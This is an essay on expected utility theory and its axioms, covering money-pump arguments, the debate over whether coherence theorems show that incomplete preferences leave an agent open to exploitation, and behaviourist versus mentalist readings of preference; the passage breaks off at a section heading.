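# Utility maximisation as a model of rational agency, and the objection that it reduces rationality to predictability

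## Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices, from whether to take the bus or a taxi to whether to press ahead with a large social reform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" to mean an entity, usually a person, capable of deliberation and action. Expected utility theory is the orthodox account of rational choice when an agent is uncertain how each option will turn out. Under this theory, the agent picks the option whose possible results are best on average in the agent's own estimation, with each result weighted by its probability.

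Lara Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces expected utility theory to letters of 1654 between Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes when a game breaks off early. Pascal proposed giving each player the average sum that the player stood to win. This led to the general rule that a gamble should be valued at its expected value, the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The rule soon faced problems. Suppose a gamble pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each step adds 50 cents to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Most people would also rather have $100 than an even chance of $50 or $150, and this preference does not seem irrational.

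Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should average the satisfaction that money brings, which grows more slowly the richer they are. He measured it by the logarithm of a person's wealth. This dealt with the St Petersburg gamble, but it gave everyone the same formula and covered only money. The modern theory avoids both limits because it starts from each agent's own preferences.

### Preferences and lotteries

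A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Theorists disagree about whether it is a pattern in the agent's choices or a state of mind that explains them. An agent who ranks two options equally is indifferent between them. An outcome is a way things may turn out, and its description has to include everything that matters to the agent. "A cup of coffee" is usually too little detail, since the same person may want coffee at breakfast and beer on a hot afternoon. A lottery is an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities. A sure thing counts as a lottery with only one outcome.

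A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. Where there is no risk, the numbers only need to show the order of those preferences. Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, imagines someone who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line, and then numbers the lines. Any numbers will do as long as higher lines get higher numbers. Because these numbers record only the order, they don't determine how she would choose when there is risk. If we know only that someone ranks coffee above tea and tea above nothing, we can't tell whether that person would give up a cup of tea for a 50% chance of coffee.

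In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern let the agent rank lotteries as well as outcomes. They compared the state of utility theory with the early study of heat, when people could tell that one body was warmer than another but could not say by how much. Thermometers later supplied a scale, and von Neumann and Morgenstern meant lotteries to supply one for preference.

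### The four axioms

Textbooks now usually state the assumptions of expected utility theory as four axioms. Here, A ≿ B means that the agent prefers A to B or is indifferent between them, and A ∼ B means that the agent is indifferent. The expression pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. For all A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
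- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and likewise for indifference. If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, there is a probability p, from 0 to 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. For any C and any p above 0, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.

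Decision theorists call preferences that obey all four axioms coherent, but each axiom can be questioned. Completeness seems reasonable when the choice is between two investment portfolios, but much less so when it is between teaching two more people to read and enabling two more people to reach sixty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves allowed that it might be more realistic to suppose that people sometimes can neither rank two alternatives nor call them equal. A well-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. An agent with intransitive preferences can find each trade in a series acceptable and still end up worse off by its own preferences.

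Continuity implies that someone who prefers $10 to nothing, and nothing to death, would accept some small enough risk of death for $10. Many people deny that they would, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that the same people would cross a street, at a small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill.

A coin toss illustrates independence. Suppose heads brings A under one option and B under the other, while tails brings C under both. Since tails makes no difference, the choice should depend only on the preference between A and B. But in 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate this principle. In one version, one of a hundred tickets is drawn, with the following prizes.

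| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is a sure $2,400, and also prefer L3 to L4, because they may well end up with nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Write u for the utility of a sum of money. Cancelling what L1 and L2 have in common, the preference for L2 requires

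0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

and cancelling what L3 and L4 have in common, the preference for L3 requires the same inequality the other way round. Some theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake and others that independence is no requirement of reason. Either way, given those descriptions of the prizes, the axioms do exclude something that people actually do.

### The theorem

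The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If lottery L yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, then

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a representation theorem, which shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. An agent's preferences among all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes obey the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M, L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The function is unique apart from its scale and zero point, meaning that the functions whose expected values represent the same preferences are exactly those of the form au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number.

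An example shows where the numbers come from. An agent likes coffee best, tea next and nothing at all least. We can set the utility of coffee at 1 and of nothing at 0. The agent then chooses between tea for certain and a lottery that gives coffee with probability p and otherwise nothing. When p is close to 0 the agent takes the tea, and when p is close to 1 it takes the lottery. By continuity, it is indifferent at some probability in between. If that probability is 60%, the utility of tea equals the lottery's expected utility, which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. A 50% chance of coffee has an expected utility of only 0.5, so the agent prefers tea.

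The same method works for any other lottery over the three outcomes. Suppose a lottery gives tea with probability 50%, coffee with probability 30% and nothing with probability 20%. The agent is indifferent between tea and a 60% chance of coffee, so by independence it is also indifferent to replacing the tea prize with that chance. The total probability of coffee is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the agent is indifferent between the whole lottery and tea for certain. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of coffee, which is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers lotteries with a larger chance.

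The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, coffee has a utility of 5, tea 3.4 and nothing 1. A 50% chance of coffee then has an expected utility of 3, which is still less than tea's. But lowering tea alone from 0.6 to 0.3 on the original scale would make the 50% chance of coffee preferable to tea, even though the order of the three options stayed the same. Hausman compares utilities to temperatures in centigrade or Fahrenheit, where only the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. The numbers therefore do not allow comparisons between people. Two agents may both be indifferent between tea and a 60% chance of coffee, although one loves coffee and the other merely finds it the least bad drink on offer.

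The replacement step also assumes that the agent is indifferent between a two-stage lottery and a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. This assumption fails for someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw. Von Neumann and Morgenstern raised this worry themselves and replied that they had in practice defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", and that a separate utility of gambling could not be stated without contradiction at that level of the theory.

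Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and interpreted them as long-run frequencies. People seldom know such frequencies outside casinos. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched in 1926. Savage's agent chooses among acts, and an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Breaking a sixth egg into an omelette, for instance, produces a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a spoiled one if it is rotten. Preferences among acts are evidence of beliefs. An agent who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely, provided that the prize is worth the same to it however the coin lands and that a different prize would not change which side it bets on. Savage included conditions of this kind in six axioms,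 along with completeness, transitivity and a counterpart of independence. Any agent that obeys the axioms has exactly one probability function P over states, and a utility function u that is unique up to scale and zero point, such that it prefers the act with the higher sum of P(s) × u(outcome of the act in s) over all states s. On the usual interpretation, P represents the agent's beliefs and u its desires.

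### Choosing as if

Both theorems concern the pattern of an agent's preferences and leave open how the agent comes to have them. The figure of 0.6 summarises the coffee drinker's preferences. It is not the reason the drinker prefers tea to a 50% chance of coffee, and the drinker need never have heard of utility. Decision theorists therefore speak of an agent that chooses *as if* it maximised expected utility. In Hausman's account, utility indicates where an option stands in a ranking and is not itself something people seek, so calling people utility maximisers means only that they never choose an option when they rank another available one higher. The economists Blume and Easley (2007) go further in *Rationality*, saying that nobody believes the mind runs a maximising algorithm and that critics of rational choice who attack this view are attacking a straw man.

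The probabilities and utilities derived from an agent's preferences may even misdescribe the agent's psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that someone's preferences could satisfy Savage's axioms but have little to do with their actual beliefs and desires, and that a different formula might fit both the preferences and the psychology better. The entry still holds that the best explanation of such orderly preferences is usually that the derived probabilities and utilities correspond to what the agent believes and wants.

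### Three uses of the theory

Economists use this mathematics to explain, predict and prescribe choices, according to Stefánsson in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Buchak distinguishes a descriptive, a normative and an interpretive use, and one of her examples, adapted from Savage, shows how much these uses differ. A man buying a car agrees to pay $200 more for one with a radio. If the car had come without a radio, at the lower price, he would not have paid $200 to have one installed.

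For someone who wants to predict choices, the two responses are data. If buyers regularly respond this way, a good model has to reproduce the behaviour, whether or not it is sensible. Psychologists and behavioural economists have found so many regular departures from expected utility that they have largely moved to other models, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point. An argument about how people ought to choose does not help predict what they will choose. Blume and Easley complain that textbooks use the money pump to support transitivity as a description of consumers, when the argument is only about what it would be foolish for a consumer to do.

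An adviser would tell the buyer that his preferences are inconsistent and that he should change one of them, whichever he chooses. If utility only summarises preferences, telling an agent to maximise expected utility amounts to telling him to have preferences that obey the axioms, without telling him what ends to pursue. In Hausman's example, a man who would rather have a side dish of mouse droppings than one of carrots breaks no rule by that preference alone. His preferences conflict only if he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy.

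Interpretation works in the opposite direction, inferring beliefs and desires from choices. Ramsey wanted to measure how strongly people believe things, and the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis later made the approach part of a general account of how people make sense of one another. The interpreter assumes that the agent is at least roughly coherent and asks which beliefs and desires would make its choices reasonable. For the car buyer, Buchak suggests looking for the coherent set of preferences closest to the ones he has. If he prefers $200 to a radio in that set, then that is what he really wants, and he made a mistake in the showroom. If no coherent set comes close, the interpreter has to stop treating the behaviour as intentional action. The interpreter therefore presupposes much of the coherence that the adviser is trying to bring about.

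In ordinary speech, choosing rationally means responding properly to reasons. Hausman accepts that description and notes that the economist's model largely leaves out deliberation, since the agent starts with a ranking and takes the highest option it believes it can get. Critics object that anyone who treats this model as an account of rationality must count any sufficiently regular behaviour as rational, including that of a mechanism that understands nothing and weighs no reasons. They argue that the axioms describe what makes an agent predictable, which may not be enough to make it rational.

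## Why rational agents are said to maximise expected utility

The representation theorems show that an agent with coherent preferences chooses as if it maximised expected utility, but they don't show why an agent should have coherent preferences. The most common argument for coherence is that if an agent's preferences violate an axiom, someone can offer it a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. This argument doesn't depend on any view about what is worth wanting, so it doesn't count against Hausman's man who prefers mouse droppings to carrots, as long as his preferences are coherent.

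### The money pump

In 1955 Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes illustrated the problem with a story about a job offer. A candidate can be a full professor at $5,000 a year (A), an associate professor at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (C). He chooses status over salary when the ranks are adjacent, so he prefers A to B and B to C. Between A and C, he chooses the extra $1,000, so he prefers C to A. Suppose he holds contract A and the department head offers him C in exchange for A and a dollar. He accepts, then pays a dollar to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. He now has his original contract and three dollars less, and his preferences give him no reason to refuse the same trades again.

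Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tries to justify all four axioms in this way. He assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least a little to get it, so the candidate can't avoid the loss by refusing on principle to pay. Gustafsson also thinks it doesn't matter that few people ever meet such a department head, because whether someone is rational should not depend on which offers they happen to get. In his view, preferences that would force a loss in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

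The classic money pump works only on cycles of strict preference, but transitivity also excludes other patterns, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, or between two and three, but she can tell one from three and likes the sweeter cup. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three, yet she prefers three to one. These preferences are intransitive but contain no cycle of strict preference. Gustafsson derives a cycle from them by letting a die decide how many lumps she gets.

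| Lottery | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| G2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| G3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

G1 gives her a better cup than G2 on a roll of 1 or 2, and an equally good one on any other roll, so she should prefer G1. By the same reasoning she should prefer G2 to G3 and G3 to G1, so a money pump will now work on her. The argument depends on comparing the lotteries roll by roll. All three give the same chance of each cup, so someone who looked only at the overall chances would be indifferent between them.

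### Foresight, plans and memory

The candidate in the story treats each trade as if it were his last. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to the argument on this ground, and Gustafsson accepts the point. Suppose the candidate knows from the start that the department head will make exactly three offers. If he ever holds B, he will pay to get A back. If he trades C for B, he will therefore end up with A and three dollars less, and he would rather stop at C. So he pays one dollar for C and refuses the other trades, and by his own preferences he has lost nothing, because he prefers C to A.

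Gustafsson avoids this by changing the offers. The candidate again holds A. The department head first offers to let him keep A for a dollar. If he refuses, he can swap A for B, and if he refuses again, he can swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the series. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. At the second he would therefore be choosing between B and C, so he would take B. At the first he is choosing between B and A less a dollar, so he pays the dollar. His foresight leads him to pay, even though he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

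Earlier money pumps against agents with foresight relied on the implausible assumption that the agent would still trust its own rationality after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this assumption by using sequences of choices that end as soon as the agent makes the recommended choice.

The candidate could also decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. Gustafsson replies that when the last offer comes, the candidate still prefers C to A, so sticking to the plan means choosing against his own preference. If he now prefers A to C because of the plan, his preferences are no longer cyclic, which is the change the argument was meant to show he should make.

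Adrian Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, disputes Gustafsson's earlier claim that the pump doesn't need a sequence of trades. Gustafsson had argued that the department head could offer all three contracts at once, and whichever one the candidate took, he would prefer another. Piper replies that a single choice can't reveal a cycle. If the candidate picks B, then B is what he most prefers, and there is no other choice for it to conflict with. He can only show a cycle by comparing the contracts in pairs, one pair at a time. Both the cycle and the pump therefore need choices spread over time, and Piper holds that an agent that can't remember its past choices and plan its future ones can't choose rationally.

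Piper develops the point about memory in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Her character Rex ranks each pair of options without recalling the pairs he ranked before. An observer can write down the resulting cycle, but in Piper's view Rex hasn't ranked the three options at all, because he applies "better than" so indiscriminately that it has no content. Another character, Clyde, has memories but reorders all his priorities at every choice. He never violates transitivity, since none of his rankings lasts long enough to conflict with the next. Piper notes that "H over F" does not contradict "F over H" in the standard notation. According to Piper, a cycle violates the concept of a genuine preference, because anyone who has that concept and ranks F over G and G over H is committed to ranking F over H at any later time.

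Piper's reply to Gustafsson assumes that preferences show themselves only in choices, a theory that Davidson and his co-authors accepted but Piper herself rejects. Gustafsson now takes a preference to be a disposition to mentally rank two options when comparing them, and a person could have three such dispositions at once that together form a cycle. Piper's account of what makes a cycle a fault is harder to dismiss. A device that swapped tokens in a circle would lose money just as the candidate does, but without memory or lasting preferences it would not be contradicting itself. The philosopher Isaac Levi went further and denied that arguments from losses spread over time have any validity. If he and Piper were both right, no money pump would prove anything, but Rabinowicz disputes Levi's view in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*.

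### Independence and the Allais choices

Allais's own example used prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. Modern versions use dollars:

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Q | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| R | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| S | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

As with the smaller prizes described earlier, many people prefer P to Q and S to R, which violates independence.

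Buchak and others argue that this pattern is rational because people may care about how a gamble's good and bad results are spread as well as their average. Other defenders count the disappointment of missing a sure million as part of the outcome, which removes the violation.

The argument against the pattern is again a money pump, which Gustafsson adapts in *Money-Pump Arguments* from one by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Someone with the Allais preferences holds a ticket that gives her R if a fair coin lands heads and Q if it lands tails. After the toss, but before she learns what she has won, the organiser will offer to swap R for S, or Q for P, for $2. She would accept either swap. Before the toss, the organiser also offers to let her keep her ticket as it is for $1, with no swap later.

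If she refuses, she will in effect have S on heads and P on tails, less $2. That gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. R on heads and Q on tails gives the same chances, and she would rather pay $1 than $2 for them, so she accepts the first offer. If she had refused every offer, she would have kept her original ticket for free. The pump requires only that she prefer the same chances at a lower price, not that she be neutral about risk. Buchak accepts a stronger principle than the one the pump requires.

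A simpler money pump works on an agent that prefers A to B, but prefers a lottery between B and C to a lottery between A and C with the same odds. Suppose it holds the lottery between B and C and knows that if B comes up, it will be offered A in exchange. It will accept, so it effectively holds the lottery between A and C, which it likes less. It will therefore pay to have the later offer withdrawn, even though it prefers A to B.

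The woman with the ticket could have avoided the loss by refusing both offers. But after the toss, she would have had to choose against her current preference to respect the one she had before it. Gustafsson thinks only her current preference should count at that point.

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, doubts that money pump arguments can show that every rational agent must avoid cyclic preferences and obey independence. She argues that these arguments rely on two different standards of success. The loss looks bad because it frustrates some basic desire, such as the desire for money. But if basic desires are the standard, an agent need not always follow its preferences among the options, and can avoid the loss by departing from them at the crucial moment. On Thoma's account, only agents who want their dispositions to choose to stay stable, over time and across situations, have to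 meet these requirements. Many people probably do want that, but a theory that doesn't prescribe people's ends can't require this desire of everyone.

### Completeness and the rule that avoids the loss

Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg and could exchange it for a long-lost wedding album. Suppose also that it prefers neither to the other. It may still not value them equally. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. If adding a dollar to the egg would not settle the choice, the agent is not indifferent. It has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

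The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A-plus) to the egg alone (A), but it can't rank the album (B) against either of them. It starts with A-plus and has no objection to trading it for B, or to then trading B for A. If it makes both trades, it has given up a dollar and gained nothing.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this kind in 1997. It is weaker than the pump for cyclic preferences, because the agent's preferences don't require it to make both trades. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, proposes a rule that prevents the loss. The agent never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A-plus for B, it therefore refuses A and keeps B. It gives up nothing by refusing, because it never preferred A to B.

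Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which offers are coming, can reason backwards and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could make the agent act against its preferences only by excluding Y for being worse than X when the agent preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given up X for a choice between two worse options.

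One commenter on the post found a case that the rule handles badly. Someone turns down X for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble goes wrong. She is then offered something slightly worse than X but much better than what she has left, and refusing it would be foolish. Thornley agreed and restricted the rule to cases in which the agent has since learned nothing about how its gambles turned out.

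The test with the extra dollar is a well-known argument that preferences can be incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out when such tests reveal incompleteness, and conclude that these tests need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump, designed to compel the agent to take the loss. The agent holds the egg and faces up to four offers:

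1. Pay $1 and keep the egg, with no more offers.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg, with no more offers.
3. Swap the egg for the album, with no more offers.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The agent can refuse all four offers and keep the egg for free. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent takes precautions: it won't pass up an option if going on might leave it with something worse and can't lead to anything better. At the fourth offer the agent might either accept or refuse, since it can't rank the egg against the album less $1. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave it with the album less $1, which is worse than the album, and couldn't bring anything it prefers to the album. So it would take the album at the third offer. At the second it would in effect choose between the egg less $2 and the album, and again it might do either. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost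 it $2 instead of $1, and couldn't bring anything it prefers to the egg less $1. So it takes the first offer and pays $1 to keep an egg it already owned.

Thornley's rule makes these precautions unnecessary. An agent that follows it won't take the album less a dollar after refusing the album, or pay $2 for the egg after refusing to pay $1. It can therefore safely turn down all four offers. Gustafsson regards options that are no longer available as sunk costs, which should make no difference to a rational choice. But the agent considers past options only when its present preferences don't settle the choice, and it has a good reason to, because doing so avoids the loss.

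Another commenter argued that Gustafsson's principle treats a preferential gap as if it were a tie. Suppose someone can't rank an apple against a banana. The principle requires her to take a banana now if waiting for the apple carries even a tiny risk that she will end up choosing a slightly worse banana. A small risk could reasonably break a tie, but she doesn't regard the apple and the banana as tied.

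### Whether any theorem proves the general claim

The title of Thornley's post refers to a claim that writers on AI safety often make. They say that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse by the agent's own preferences than another available strategy. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none that proves this.

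The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey connect axioms with utility functions and are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But these arguments, like a theorem by Richard Cox, constrain beliefs and not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to linking domination with expected utility. It shows that a policy for acting on observations escapes domination exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, but they need further assumptions that an opponent can reject, such as that options already turned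 down don't matter.

Several commenters objected to the title, saying that the theorems exist and are plainly about coherence in some sense. One compared Thornley's claim to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting on the grounds that their assumptions may not hold. This is mostly a disagreement about the word "coherence", and it does not affect Thornley's reading of the theorems.

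In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose essays the post criticises, tried to supply the missing proof. He wrote that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. Adding the complete class theorem, he argued, would then give a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that an agent following the rule would object to the swap that completed the pump. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of an agent that is incoherent but not dominated. Without one, he suggested, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which has no preferences and so can't lose by acting on them. He added that an agent is also dominated when it passes up free money. Another commenter replied that someone who can't rank an apple against a banana can still happily trade the apple for a banana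 and $10,000.

A stronger objection is that someone who watches only the choices of an agent that follows the rule may not see its incomplete preferences and memory. They may instead see an agent that values equally the options it first chose between. As the agent turns down more options, the rule leaves it less freedom, and its behaviour comes to resemble that of an agent with complete preferences. Thornley conceded that after a sufficiently wide variety of choices the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, but added that this might take a very long time or never happen. If preferences are just patterns of choice, there may eventually be no difference between this agent and a utility maximiser.

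The rule also has the drawback that the agent must remember what it has turned down, and one commenter asked whether the agent could put that memory to better use. Thornley's proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face. He later said he had become less sure that this assumption is reasonable for advanced AI agents, and conceded that there may be reason to expect such agents to have transitive preferences without it.

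### How well the arguments support each axiom

The arguments most strongly support the ban on cycles of strict preference. Foresight doesn't protect an agent with a cycle, and Gustafsson's argument against cycles does not assume completeness. Thornley's rule would save the candidate's dollar. But after refusing to pay for A and refusing B, the candidate would have to keep A even though he prefers C, because C is worse than the B he turned down. With the die lotteries, Gustafsson can also rule out cycles that include some indifference, again without assuming completeness.

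The pump against the Allais preferences and the simpler pump for independence don't need completeness either. Together they make a serious case for independence, but a less secure one than the case against cycles, because the woman with the ticket can stick to a plan she preferred before the toss, whereas the candidate's cycle leaves him with no best plan. These pumps don't establish the full axioms of transitivity and independence, and Gustafsson's arguments for the full axioms do assume completeness. Without completeness, those arguments can't rule out someone who prefers A to B and B to C but can't rank A against C.

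For continuity, Gustafsson claims only something close to a money pump. Suppose someone would not accept any risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar. She will pay a fixed fee to make an almost certain good outcome certain, even if the fee removes only a one-in-a-trillion risk. An exploiter can collect the fee while giving up almost nothing, but she does get something for her money. Gustafsson acknowledges that some preferences satisfy the other three axioms and violate continuity, yet do not expose the person who holds them to a sure loss.

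Completeness has the least support, and a single utility function depends on it. One commenter on Thornley's post suggested that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences might instead behave as if it had a set of utility functions and picked one at random before it started choosing. It would prefer one option to another only when every function in the set ranked the first higher. Thornley thought that this roughly matched a published theorem. Such an agent would choose the egg and a dollar over the egg alone, because all its utility functions rank the egg and a dollar higher, but no single function would describe its preferences between the egg and the album.

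## Whether utility describes behaviour or a state of mind

If the choices of the agent with the egg and the album never showed a gap in its preferences, would the gap still exist? The answer depends on what a preference is. On the behaviourist reading, an agent prefers one option to another if it chooses, or would choose, that option when both are available. A utility function is then a compact description of a pattern of choices. On the mentalist reading, a preference is a state of mind that causes choices and helps to explain them, and a utility function measures that state. Hausman, for example, takes a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another, given everything the agent considers relevant. Okasha observes in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015) that philosophers usually adopt the mentalist reading and economists the behaviourist one.

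The objection that the model reduces rationality to predictability applies mainly to the behaviourist reading. On this reading, having a utility function just means choosing in a certain pattern, so anything that shows the pattern has one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends this reading and counts its breadth as a strength. The theory covers every consistent chooser, whatever its psychology, and researchers have applied it to rats and pigeons. But if being rational also just means fitting the axioms, a mechanism that weighs no reasons can be rational too. A mentalist can reply that such a mechanism has no preferences, however regular its movements are.

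### Revealed preference

The behaviourist reading grew out of the economics of consumer demand. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces its history. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to remove the last traces of utility from the subject. Most economists believed nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson wanted to derive the theory's predictions from purchases alone. His main assumption, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she never buys the second when she could afford the first.

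Suppose a basket of four loaves and one cheese costs $6, a basket of two loaves and three cheeses costs $8, and a shopper buys the second. The next week bread costs more and cheese costs less, so the first basket costs $9 and the second $7, and she buys the first. Both times she could have afforded the other basket, so her purchases violate the axiom.

In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to chains of purchases and showed that the theory then had the same implications for demand as one that starts from a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now estimate such functions from observed choices and use them to predict other choices.

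*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) separates two claims covered by the phrase "revealed preference". The first is that economists should use only choices as evidence. The second is that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices. A person can accept the first and reject the second, just as archaeologists study pots to learn about the people who used them. Only the second claim is behaviourist in the relevant sense. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended both claims in *The case for mindless economics* (2008).

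### The last apple

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to the word "revealed" in "revealed preference". In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he pointed out that choices can reveal a preference only if there is a preference behind them. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he rejected the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent on their own, arguing that nobody can tell whether they are consistent without referring to something else, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

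His best-known example concerns a dinner guest and a fruit basket. One apple is left, and the guest can take nothing (x) or take the apple (y). Out of politeness she takes nothing. If the basket had held a second apple (z), she would have taken y. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, write the two choices as

C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y},

where C gives what she chooses from each menu. The choices violate the weak axiom, because she takes x when she could have y and takes y when she could have x. They also violate a condition called contraction consistency, which requires anyone who chooses an option from a menu to choose it again after some of the other options have gone. Yet her behaviour is perfectly sensible. Another guest might make the same two choices because he was confused about what he wanted, and a record of the choices would not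 distinguish him from her.

In another of Sen's examples, the menu carries information. A man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered him tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine would change what he believes about the house, even though the tea would be the same. Here too, he has a good reason to reverse his choice when the menu grows.

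Bossert and Suzumura try to save the revealed preference approach by adding norms to it. For each menu, they list the options a norm forbids and require the agent's choice to be at least as good as every permitted option. In the dinner guest's case, the norm forbids taking y when the menu is {x, y}. Since she may then take only x, we can't infer from that choice how she ranks the two. When she takes y from the larger menu, she shows that she ranks taking an apple at least as high as taking nothing, and both choices fit that ranking.

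However, the norm comes from outside the choices, and Bossert and Suzumura accept Sen's point that choices alone can't show whether someone is rational. The observer also needs independent evidence of the norm. Otherwise the observer could suppose that, on every menu, some norm forbade whatever the guest didn't choose, and then any choices would look consistent.

### Describing the options

A behaviourist can answer Sen more simply by saying that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options, so the guest never reverses a choice. But the behaviourist then needs a rule for deciding which differences make two options distinct, and the rule must not refer to the guest's motives.

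Mistaken beliefs raise a similar problem. Beck describes Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam prefers to eat wasabi by the spoonful will be bad at predicting what she eats next. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) concedes that economists must account for what agents believe about their options, but denies that this commits them to any view about what moves agents to choose. She proposes that the description of an option must agree with the agent's beliefs. It must also include any feature, such as being the last apple, that would change the agent's choice if the agent believed it to be present or absent.

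Beck replies that a feature makes a difference to someone's choices because that person's preferences track it. If so, Thoma's rule picks out the same features as a rule that mentions preferences openly, and differs only in wording. But an observer who added and removed apples could learn that the last one matters to the guest without learning whether she is polite, superstitious or afraid of her host. That is probably enough to predict what she will take, but not to judge whether she is sensible to leave the apple, because that depends on why she leaves it.

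### Motives that choices don't show

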